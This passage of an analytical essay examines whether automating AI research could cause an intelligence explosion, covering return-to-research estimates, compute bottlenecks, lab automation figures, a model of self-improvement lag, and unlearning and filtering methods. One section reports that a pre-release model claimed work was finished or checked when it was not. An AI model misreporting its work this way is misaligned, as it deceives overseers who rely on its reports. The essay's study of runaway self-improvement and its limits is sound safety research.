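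The threshold is no firmer than the estimate. It depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published figures differ widely. The table keeps research effort tripling each year and changes only the growth of algorithmic efficiency:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
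| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

The first two rows use estimates for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The last two use estimates for the whole process, including later training. If the 9 per cent were right, the highest of these estimates would already put the loop above the threshold. Faster growth in research effort would increase the amount each point has to add. If effort were growing fivefold a year and efficiency only threefold, for example, each point would have to add about 23 per cent.

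Treating better algorithms as if they were more chips has another problem. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, and found that most of the gains from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If developers stopped adding chips, later improvements might help less than past ones did. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they kept making the runs larger, and that with a fixed supply of chips they might look for a different kind of algorithm. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many such algorithms there are.

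The calibration also leaves out money. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which produce better models. This feedback loop could lift the total above 1 when the software loop alone falls short, but it is slower because companies have to raise the money and build the data centres.

### What does more research buy?

Eth and Davidson are among several groups who have estimated the return to software research from historical data. The others include Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and Ege Erdil and colleagues. Tadepalli collects them:

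| Estimate | What it measures | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

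Most of the central values are above 1, which favours acceleration after full automation. But most of the ranges include values below 1, and the estimates have several weaknesses. The data come from years when computing power was also growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to algorithms may have needed more chips. Most of the estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model, although the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently developers can run one. Ho and Whitfill count researchers from the author lists of published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which probably makes the returns look too low.

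In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use Ho and Whitfill's figures to project how quickly progress might speed up. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eth and Davidson. They assume full automation, no other bottlenecks and a first doubling of efficiency in 4.5 months. Under these assumptions, progress reaches ten times today's pace in about a year and a half.

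That date depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. Chan and colleagues use averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, but the Jones model normally allows no λ above 1, because of duplicated effort. With the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about 44 months if λ were 0.5. All of these are fast, but the projection is much less precise than "a year and a half" suggests.

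In late October 2026 Tadepalli published estimates for separate conditions on efficiency and capability. Four pooled estimates put efficiency growth at about 2.5 times a year, while laboratory staff have grown by about 2.4 times, which gives the return of 1.07 in the table. The efficiency condition is met when the return is above 1, so this estimate only just meets it.

The capability estimate starts with METR's measure of a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. The calculation uses the spread of lengths among METR's 96 timed test tasks to convert longer horizons into a share of research work. On that basis, each doubling lets AI do 60 per cent of the work that only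 humans could do before. The resulting capability return is 3.45, well above the required 1. However, METR chose those tasks to test AI systems, and they may be a poor sample of researchers' work.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. The ranges are partly judgement, so this is not a 49 per cent probability of an explosion. The result is more useful for showing what we don't know, because uncertainty about efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 per cent of the variation in the outcome. The pooled estimates of that progress range from about 9 per cent a year to more than threefold a year.

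These results are compatible with a loop that is too weak today, because Tadepalli's conditions describe where growth is heading as AI takes on more research tasks, while the 9 per cent figure describes the recent past.

### Are experiments the bottleneck?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the chips available for experiments, most of the new researchers might have little to do. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power for running models could support about 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's. Leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers, so with the same stock of chips for experiments, each researcher would have a few thousandths or less of the computing power that a researcher has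 now.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power. Chips have become much cheaper relative to salaries, so a laboratory that can easily substitute between chips and staff should have shifted its spending towards chips. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage rise in computing power per employee when salaries rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing. Extra researchers can make up for missing chips if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, a shortage of chips eventually stops them from helping. In that case, an explosion would require new ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

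They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and analysed them in two ways:

- If total research computing power is what matters, the elasticity is 2.58, and labour can replace chips quite easily.
- If what matters is the number of experiments close to the size of the leading models, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

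So the same data support either conclusion, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Neither result is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one-third of the power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second result badly wrong. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. The definitions may differ, but it is hard to have much confidence in the one-third assumption.

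Eth and Davidson consider the computing power that experiments need a real obstacle, but think there are possible workarounds. The most obvious is to use better algorithms to run experiments with less computing power. But those algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to train the leading models, and if developers respond by training even more capable models, the experiments need to grow too. Testing ideas on small models and extrapolating to large ones would help more, but in Whitfill and Wu's second analysis, this removes the bottleneck only if AI researchers keep getting better at learning from small experiments. That seems possible. A laboratory could test it by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and computing power, but the trial would be expensive.

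### What do the laboratories report?

Outsiders can see little of how companies use AI in their own research. Most of the available figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose what to publish and have an interest in looking advanced:

- Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025.
- It also reports that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
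- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. The figure for its 2025 models was 50 per cent.
- Anthropic's automation index put the share of research and development that AI did with only high-level human supervision at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from about 1 per cent early in the year.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

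The automation index comes closest to measuring the loop. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic built it by dividing its model research into 378 categories of task, weighting each by the staff time spent on it, and rating how far AI had automated it. But Anthropic has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or see which tasks remain to be automated.

The share of the work that AI does also differs from the gain in research speed. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the other 74 per cent at their old pace, research would go 35 per cent faster. The true gain could be larger, since AI also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, if people spend much of their time checking AI's work. The number of lines of code is an even weaker guide, because a programmer who can produce code easily may write more than the job needs. An eightfold increase over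 the 16-point rise on the index would be 14 per cent a point, still just short of the threshold.

OpenAI's hundredfold increase, the most dramatic-sounding of these figures, must have started from a share of 1 per cent or less, because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent. The increase shows that OpenAI now finds AI coding worth much more computing power than before, but not how much faster the research goes as a result.

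Developers' own tests also show limits. Their models generally beat people who have spent 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but do poorly at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, OpenAI's latest model when they wrote, still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced staff can complete in hours or days. People may become the bottleneck in a laboratory that depends on them for such work, however much code the AI writes.

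### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models now contribute to their own development but doubts that this will lead to a fast takeoff. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that the usual case for a fast takeoff needs a closed loop in which models improve models, larger gains each time, and no friction that uses up the gains. He expects friction to keep the gains from compounding, for three reasons.

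Lambert thinks automated research is too narrow. An agent can be very good at lowering a single test score, but a leading model has to do many things at once, and most of the difficulty is in gaining the last few per cent without making something else worse. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, people were very excited about software that would search for better model designs automatically, but it never changed his job.

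He also expects extra agents to add less and less. A researcher can benefit greatly from running three or four at once, but few people could think up 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Finally, people will still decide which projects get computing power that costs billions of dollars, and those decisions involve company politics.

Cunningham and colleagues see signs that running more AI agents as researchers currently adds little. They cite an experiment in which METR let an agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, although this result comes from a single run.

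Lambert's other arguments rest mainly on his experience of building models. They are good reasons to expect losses, but he does not estimate their size, and a loop with large losses can still have a product above 1. Human supervision also limits the loop less if AI learns to assign and check the work of other agents, though Lambert expects the models to have the same difficulty. He predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. As with chess ratings, that depends on the scale, since a steady gain in points on the Epoch index means exponential growth in the combined effect of algorithms and chips.

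Chan and colleagues consider much the same frictions but are more worried. They find the evidence on experiments mixed, have no direct evidence on whether long training runs would hold progress back, and lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Still, they see a coherent path to an explosion and write that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching" the threshold. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this claim, so it depends on the same uncertain calibration and should not count as a second estimate. The larger group adds a judgement, shared by researchers inside and outside the companies, that the possibility of an explosion is serious enough to prepare for.

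### Could only part of AI accelerate?

AI may become very good at improving some parts of the training process but stay poor at improving others, which would then become a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs on the chips already uses 50 per cent of their capacity, improving it can at most double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which the loop passes the threshold for a while and then drops below it when the easy improvements run out. A few months of rapid progress would be weak evidence that an explosion had begun.

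Acceleration could also be confined to certain abilities. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, and computers can check much of that work quickly, as they can with mathematics and programming. Progress in fields such as biology often depends on results from the physical world that are slow or costly to get. Cunningham and colleagues call the quickly checked abilities narrow and the others broad, and show that narrow abilities could accelerate while broad ones did not. They think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration across all abilities.

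Current incentives don't favour broad abilities growing while skill at AI research lags behind, because the work that is easiest to check is also among the most useful to AI laboratories. Faster progress in AI research alone also wouldn't necessarily stay limited to that field. An AI system that was good only at optimising algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which other models could then use to learn biology.

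## Is slower growth in self-improvement enough to prevent an explosion?

A developer who wanted capable systems without a runaway loop might try to make self-improvement ability grow more slowly than general capability. For example, a system could become ten times as capable overall but only five times as good at AI research. A simple mathematical model suggests that this would often fail, because preventing an explosion depends on whether self-improvement ability grows more slowly than research gets harder. The model is this article's own illustration and adapts the Jones equation to AI labour.

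### A model of the lag

Let G be general capability and S be self-improvement ability. Both start at 1, and they are related by

S = G^γ

The exponent γ is the elasticity of S with respect to G. If γ is 1, the two rise in proportion. If γ is 0.7, a tenfold rise in G brings a fivefold rise in S, and a thousandfold rise in G brings only a 126-fold rise in S. For any γ below 1, S falls further behind as G rises.

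Suppose that the system does all the research that improves it. Then

dG/dt = k × S × G^(1 − β)

As before, k sets the overall speed and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Putting G^γ in place of S gives

dG/dt = k × G^(1 + γ − β)

Ord starts from this equation, with r equal to 1 + γ − β. Growth is singular whenever γ is greater than β, whether γ is above or below 1. A 1 per cent rise in G increases the system's research output by γ per cent but makes the next percentage gain β per cent harder to get, so growth speeds up if γ is larger.

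The table sets β at 0.5 and k at 0.1 a year, so that G starts out growing by 10 per cent a year in every row:

| γ | G after 10 years | G after 20 years | G after 40 years | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | infinite | – | 20 years (2/k) |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | 12.9 | 3,125 | 50 years (5/k) |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 | never |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 19 | never |

With γ at 0.7, self-improvement ability (S) lags general capability (G) throughout. By year 40, G has risen 3,125-fold and S only 280-fold. But both still pass every finite level by year 50, so the lag delays this by 30 years without preventing it. With γ at 0.5, growth is exponential. With γ at 0.3, G equals (1 + 0.2kt)^5, and its yearly growth falls from 10 per cent to less than 6 per cent by year 40.

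The developer wants an outcome like the one in the last row, but whether growth is slow there depends on k. Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year, which corresponds to a k of about 1.1. If full automation made research ten times as fast at first, G would rise about 335-fold in the first year, even with γ at 0.3. Growth would then slow and never become singular, but it would easily count as an explosion by Good's comparison with past rates of progress.

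### How much lag would be enough?

The model leaves out duplicated effort. If research output rises only as S^λ, the condition for singular growth becomes λ × γ > β, which has the same form as the condition on efficiency in Tadepalli's model. Staying below the threshold requires γ to be less than β/λ, which is 1 divided by the return to research.

If G stands for software efficiency, estimates of that return give a rough target for γ. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models is 1.89, so γ would have to be below 0.53. Self-improvement ability could then rise at most 11-fold while G rose 100-fold. The limit would be 4-fold at one end of their range and 74-fold at the other. With Erdil and colleagues' central estimate for computer chess, 0.83, growth would fade even if self-improvement ability kept pace with G. A developer who aimed for the middle of Ho and Whitfill's range could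 hold self-improvement ability far behind general capability and still end up above the threshold.

The lag may also change as systems improve. Cunningham and colleagues note that research productivity rose much more between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-1 and GPT-2. Suppose γ is 0.3 until G reaches 100, and 1 after that. With the other values from the table, growth slows from 10 per cent a year to 4 per cent over 76 years. It then speeds up, and G reaches infinity about 50 years later. Decades of slowing growth would therefore have been poor evidence that growth would stay slow.

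### Prices, caps and floors

Instead of changing γ, a developer or a government could make self-improvement more expensive, limit how fast capability grows, or make each cycle take longer. The next table leaves γ at 1 and β at 0.5, so that growth is singular unless something stops it, and again sets k at 0.1 a year:

| Limit | G after 10 years | G after 20 years | G after 40 years | Time to infinity |
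|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | infinite | – | 20 years |
| Constant tenfold price | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 200 years |
| Price that rises as G^0.4 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 165 | 100 years |
| Price that rises as G^0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 | never |
| Growth of at most 20 per cent a year | 4.0 | 30 | 1,600 | never |
| One year for every cycle | 3.4 | 53 | a number with almost 800 digits | never |

A limit that raises the research effort needed for every improvement by a constant factor of ten divides k by ten and so moves the date of infinity from 2/k to 20/k. It doesn't change the exponent, just as the baseline productivity of research changes the pace in Burtsev's model but not the reproduction number. In the table, this limit is very effective for forty years. But a laboratory can overcome it by spending more. Research effort at the leading laboratories has been roughly tripling each year, and at that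 rate a laboratory could make up for a tenfold increase in the effort needed in about two years and a hundredfold increase in about four.

A price that rises as G^θ changes the exponent to 1 + γ − θ − β. If γ is 1 and β is 0.5, G no longer reaches infinity in finite time once θ reaches 0.5. In the equation, such a price is equivalent to a lag, since one that rises as G^0.3 has the same effect as lowering γ from 1 to 0.7. The choice of θ leaves little room for error. When G reaches 100, the price is 10 if θ is 0.5 and 6.3 if θ is 0.4, but with θ at 0.4, G still reaches infinity in year 100.

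The factor that slows growth also has to keep rising. Suppose that it rises as G^0.5 for 92 years, until G is 10,000 and the factor is 100, and that it then stays at 100. G reaches infinity 20 years later, which is as long as it would have taken from the start with no slowdown.

A cap on the growth rate works even if nobody knows γ or β, but someone still has to measure G. In the table, growth reaches the cap in year 10 and is exponential from then on. Ord points out that limiting the absolute gain each year, rather than the percentage gain, turns the curve into a straight line. If the yearly gain could never exceed its value in year 10, G would be 28 in year 40 instead of 1,600.

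Any minimum generation time also prevents G from becoming infinite in finite time, by Ord's theorem, but that alone may do little to slow growth. In the last row, every cycle takes a year and the gain from each is larger than the one before. G rises from about 5,900 in year 25 to about 6 million billion in year 30. To keep growth slow, a developer would have to limit both how short each cycle could be and how much it could add.

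Preventing singular growth and keeping growth slow are therefore separate aims. The constant price does not prevent the singularity, but G rises by only 60 per cent in 40 years. The one-year cycle prevents the singularity but allows the fastest growth of any limit in the table. For people living through those 40 years, the constant price would be much safer than the one-year cycle, as long as nobody paid to get past it.

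### Limits that already exist

The need to retrain models slows software progress by a roughly constant factor. Forethought ran its 100-day simulation with four sets of assumptions about how quickly software progress would speed up. In every case, retraining made the process take about three to three and a half times as long, whether it would otherwise have taken 1.3 months or 8 months.

Data could become harder to produce as AI improves. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that the loop needs better data but not ever more of it, because software progress means getting the same capabilities from less data and less computing power. Developers now get much of their better data from people, by paying experts to demonstrate tasks or by building exercises around software that people wrote. Above the human level, AI would have to produce better data than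 any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion without stopping it, partly because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. With the values in the table, that conclusion holds only if the resources needed to produce better data grow more slowly than G^0.5, and nobody has measured how quickly they grow.

A ceiling on self-improvement ability would be a stronger limit than either of these. If S couldn't rise above 10, G would eventually grow only as the square of time, and would be about 270 in year 40. A fixed stock of chips would impose such a ceiling if extra researchers couldn't make up for a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu point out that if finding ideas got easier fast enough to overcome this ceiling, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

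Chips might also limit capability directly. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only when training runs are large enough to use them. If training compute is fixed, capability in this example rises for a while and then stops, no matter how good the algorithms become. Developers could raise both ceilings by buying more chips, so the ceilings limit a loop that runs on software alone much more than one that also brings in money for hardware.

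### What does ordinary learning add?

In the model so far, the system gets better only through its own research. Real systems also become more capable through ordinary learning. Suppose that learning alone would make G grow by 10 per cent a year, and that self-improvement costs 100 times as much as it would without a limit:

dG/dt = k × G + (k/100) × G^1.5

The first term is ordinary learning and the second is self-improvement, with γ − β still at 0.5. The second term starts at a hundredth of the first and equals it when the square root of G reaches 100, by which point G has grown 10,000-fold.

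| G | Year | Yearly growth rate | Share of growth from self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 44 | 11% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 78 | 20% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 90 | 110% | 91% |
| infinite | 92 | – | – |

Over the first 44 years, the growth rate rises by less than one percentage point, which would be very hard to notice in real data. Self-improvement stays the smaller term for 78 years, and G reaches infinity only 14 years after that.

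Ordinary learning also makes a fixed slowdown of self-improvement much less effective. If the system could improve only through its own research, a hundredfold slowdown would postpone infinity from year 20 to year 2,000. With ordinary learning, infinity arrives in year 92, because learning raises G, a higher G raises S, and S eventually grows large enough to outweigh the slowdown. A thousandfold slowdown would add only 46 more years. A fixed slowdown is therefore least reliable when general capability keeps growing by other means, which is what the developer wants.

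The result is much better if γ is below β. With γ at 0.3, the self-improvement term shrinks relative to the learning term as G rises, even without a price. The growth rate falls towards the 10 per cent that comes from learning alone, so general capability can keep growing exponentially. This assumes that ordinary learning never gets harder. If it did, growth would be slower, but a loop with γ above β would still take over eventually.

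### Slower on which scale?

There is no agreed scale for general capability, and γ depends on the scale used. Suppose two researchers study the same system, but one measures capability by G and the other by H, which is G², so a tenfold rise on the first scale is a hundredfold rise on the second. If γ is 1 on the first scale, the first researcher finds that self-improvement ability keeps pace with general capability, while the second finds that it rises only as H^0.5 and concludes that it lags.

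Squaring the scale also halves β, from 0.5 to 0.25. On both scales γ is twice β, so capability becomes infinite in finite time, and on the same date. The choice of scale can therefore change whether self-improvement lags behind general capability, but not whether it lags behind the difficulty of research.

Published models have the same property. Tadepalli notes that the level of technology has no natural units, so data can determine only the ratios of its elasticities, not their individual values. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, rescaling the capability index changes two of the elasticities in opposite directions and leaves their product the same.

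Caps on growth lack this property. A limit of 20 per cent annual growth in G allows 40 per cent in H. On a logarithmic scale such as a chess rating, a limit on the points gained each year still allows exponential growth in the underlying strength. A limit on the growth of "capability" is therefore undefined without a specified measure. The measurements would also have to be precise. Ord warns that very small differences near the threshold determine how the loop behaves, while all our measurements of intelligence are rough and noisy.

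### Narrow and broad capabilities

A single number for general capability can hide which abilities are growing. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of narrow and broad capabilities, better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capabilities help find the next algorithms. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms therefore doesn't include broad capabilities.

Growth in broad capabilities depends on how much they rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent, and on whether that amount falls as algorithms improve. Suppose that efficiency grows with an exponent of 1.2, above the threshold of 1, and that each 1 per cent gain in efficiency always raises broad capabilities by 0.5 per cent. Broad capabilities then grow at half the percentage rate of efficiency, but their growth also accelerates so, as with γ, a constant lag is not enough to prevent an explosion.

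The acceleration stays narrow only if the 0.5 keeps falling by more than 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency. If it falls by 0.3 per cent each time, broad capabilities never reach 5.3 times their starting level, however much efficiency improves.

Cunningham and colleagues think the number might fall because practical fields lack the necessary data, whereas computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. Ord similarly doubts that unlimited computing power would make current systems good at work whose results can't be rated cleanly and automatically. Chan and colleagues add that AI might become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it was superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. But a system that was superhuman only at hacking could still do a great deal of damage.

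A developer who wants useful systems without a runaway loop needs the opposite pattern, in which broad capabilities rise and narrow ones stay low. Under the condition, better algorithms could make a system much better at medicine or law without any acceleration, as long as they did not also make it much better at finding algorithms. But Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division between the two kinds of capability a strong simplification, because many parts of mathematics and most of programming could accelerate along with the ability to optimise algorithms.

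## Can a capable model be made poor at AI research?

To keep γ low, a developer would need a model that keeps improving at medicine, law or bookkeeping while its skill at AI research falls behind. No developer is known to have trained a model with that aim. Anthropic came closest in June 2026, when it deliberately weakened the help one of its models gave people building rival systems.

### Do abilities rise together?

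Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues compared about 80 models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A single weighted average of each model's scores accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation between models, and three such numbers accounted for about 97 per cent. The second number mostly measured how good a model was at mathematics and programming for its general level. That is mildly encouraging for the prospect of making a capable model poor at AI research, which relies heavily on both skills.

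Newer models show much the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which was its most capable model when it came out in June, includes these comparisons with the earlier Opus 4.8:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions (HealthBench) | 59.3 | 62.7 |
| Legal work (Legal Agent Benchmark) | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| Difficult academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam, no tools) | 49.8 | 59.0 |
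| Programming (SWE-bench Pro) | 69.2 | 80.3 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 33 times | 70 times |
| Turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks | 8.8% | 88.4% |

Mythos 5 does better on every task in the table, including the one taken directly from AI research. The sizes of the gains can't be compared because each task has its own scale.

The correlations between models' abilities are weaker evidence against separation than they look. Pupils who do well in mathematics also tend to do well in history, but a school that stopped teaching history would soon have pupils who were good at mathematics and bad at history. Developers train their models on similar mixtures of text and code and want them to be good at everything, so the correlations only show what happens when nobody tries to hold one ability back.

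Sometimes an ability falls behind by accident. Opus 4.8 scores a point higher than Opus 4.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it achieved only a 33-fold speedup on the training task, compared with 51-fold for Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 typically judged its result good enough after one round of follow-up improvements and stopped. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so it had kept most of the skill but used it less consistently. An instruction to keep going might well correct this.

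A better test is to change a model's training and see which abilities change. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues did this in 2024 with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Models trained on code as well as text did up to 8.2 per cent better at reasoning in ordinary language, and up to 4.2 per cent better on knowledge of the world, than models trained on text alone. A developer who left out all code to make a model bad at AI research would therefore also lose some general reasoning. The developer would lose more commercially, because programming is one of the main things customers pay for.

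### What is special about AI research?

The case for separating skill at AI research from general capability is that the research takes more than programming and mathematics. Someone who trains a leading model also has to know how to keep a run going across thousands of chips, which data to mix and in what proportions, and which results from small experiments will hold in large ones. Much of this knowledge is unpublished, and even excellent programmers take years to acquire it. A model could in principle be good at programming and mathematics but lack this knowledge.

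Current models are, roughly, better at engineering than at research judgement. Anthropic reports that AI speeds up its work mainly in engineering, and much less in research judgement. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR found that it could solve some software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading-edge research projects lasting several weeks.

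But these weaknesses don't seem to be specific to AI research. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 by its own staff. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. Both faults would also matter in other work, such as accounting. Biologists who tested the model found that it rarely produced ideas they considered new, and that it tended to accept the user's framing of a problem even when it had noticed a flaw in the plan. This seems very similar to the poor judgement that METR saw. If the same general weakness causes both, fixing it for biologists would also fix it for AI researchers.

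The remaining specialised part is mostly knowledge: facts, recipes and practical experience of training large models. Researchers have tried three main ways of keeping particular knowledge out of a model.

### Leaving it out of the training data

The simplest is never to show the model the material. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried to produce a model that was ignorant of the biology most relevant to weapons. They worked as follows:

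1. They drew up a list of telltale terms, and a program set aside every document that contained several of them.
2. A small language model, trained to recognise dangerous material, read the documents that had been set aside and decided which to remove.
3. They trained a new model of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on everything else.

The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The resulting model did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the model on relevant text. The model resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words), more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could withstand.

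Filtering doesn't always work as well. Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025 with material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would score 25. The filter therefore removed only about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, though it didn't noticeably harm the model's other abilities.

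In 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford made the method more precise by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a model could still learn from the harmless parts of a page. They removed medical content as a stand-in for something dangerous. For their largest models, which had nearly 2 billion parameters, reaching a given level of medical skill would have taken about 7,000 times as much computing power with the filtered data as with the full data.

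The slowdown factor grew with model size. A slowdown that keeps growing can prevent an explosion, while a constant one only postpones it. If a developer tripled its training compute every year, it would take about eight years to make up a fixed factor of 7,000, and longer if the factor kept growing. Rathi and Radford measured this over a limited range of small models, so nobody knows whether the trend continues in larger ones. The developer could also put the medical text back.

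### Removing it afterwards

Filtering requires training a new model, which is extremely expensive for a leading one. Unlearning methods edit a finished model instead. A widely used one, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs two collections of text, one on the subject to be removed and one on everything else:

1. The developer runs the unwanted text through the model and records the activity inside one of its layers.
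2. The developer adjusts the weights to push that activity towards a random pattern, so that later layers can make no sense of it.
3. The developer also runs the ordinary text through the model, and penalises any change in the activity that it produces.

In a model with 7 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent. The model's score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 58.1 to 57.1. But the losses on that test were concentrated in neighbouring subjects such as virology and computer security, so the overall score understates the damage there.

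The larger problem is that the edit blocked the model's access to the knowledge without erasing it. Jakub Łucki and colleagues showed later in 2024 that training the edited model on just ten unrelated examples could bring back most of what it seemed to have lost.

In 2025, Bruce Lee and colleagues found a way to make the removal last. They applied an ordinary unlearning method to a model, added random noise to the weights of a copy, and trained the copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The knowledge still hidden in the unlearned model had no effect on those outputs, so little of it survived in the copy. In small experiments, the copy resisted retraining about as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60 to 80 per cent as much computing power to produce.

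One of those experiments is closer to AI research than the biology tests are, because it removed a skill instead of a body of facts. The model lost the ability to multiply and divide but could still add and subtract. This shows that a skill can be removed without losing closely related ones, at least in a small model and when the boundary between them is perfectly clear.

### Confining it to parts that can be deleted

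In the third approach, developers let the model learn the unwanted subject but control where it is stored. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name gradient routing, and Igor Shilov and colleagues published an improved version in December 2025. It has four steps:

1. Reserve some of the weights in the network for the unwanted subject.
2. When a training text is labelled as belonging to that subject, let it change only the reserved weights.
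3. When a text is labelled as ordinary, run the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learns to manage without them.
4. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

Routing has an advantage over filtering when some of the labels are wrong. If a filter misses a dangerous text, the whole network learns from it. With routing, one part of the network already stores such material, and much of what the network learns from the mislabelled text ends up there too.

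Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English Wikipedia and then removed its knowledge of biology. When some labels were wrong, their method removed more of this knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. Restoring it took seven times as many training steps as it did after Li's unlearning method. Their method made training slightly less efficient.

A developer who uses routing can also keep the complete model and release only the reduced one. This makes it easy to give trusted customers more than the public gets, but it is less reassuring if the aim is to slow down the developer's own research.

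### Would these methods work on AI research?

None of these experiments targeted AI research, and apparently no other published experiment has. Most of them removed facts about biology or medicine, which differ from AI research in several important ways.

A page about a virus is fairly easy to recognise, but data useful for AI research would be much harder to label. Programs that train neural networks are ordinary programs, built from the same mathematics as weather models and financial forecasts. A filter strict enough to remove everything useful for AI research would also remove a good deal of statistics and programming, and a looser one would leave enough for a capable model to work out the rest.

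The model could also catch up by reading. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. This weakness is tolerable for weapons, since the information may be hard to find, but much of the AI literature is free online. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 gets up to a million tokens of text at once, enough for several dozen research papers. A model with general research skills but no knowledge of neural networks could presumably learn a lot from those. The papers wouldn't include a developer's unpublished methods, but its own staff could supply them.

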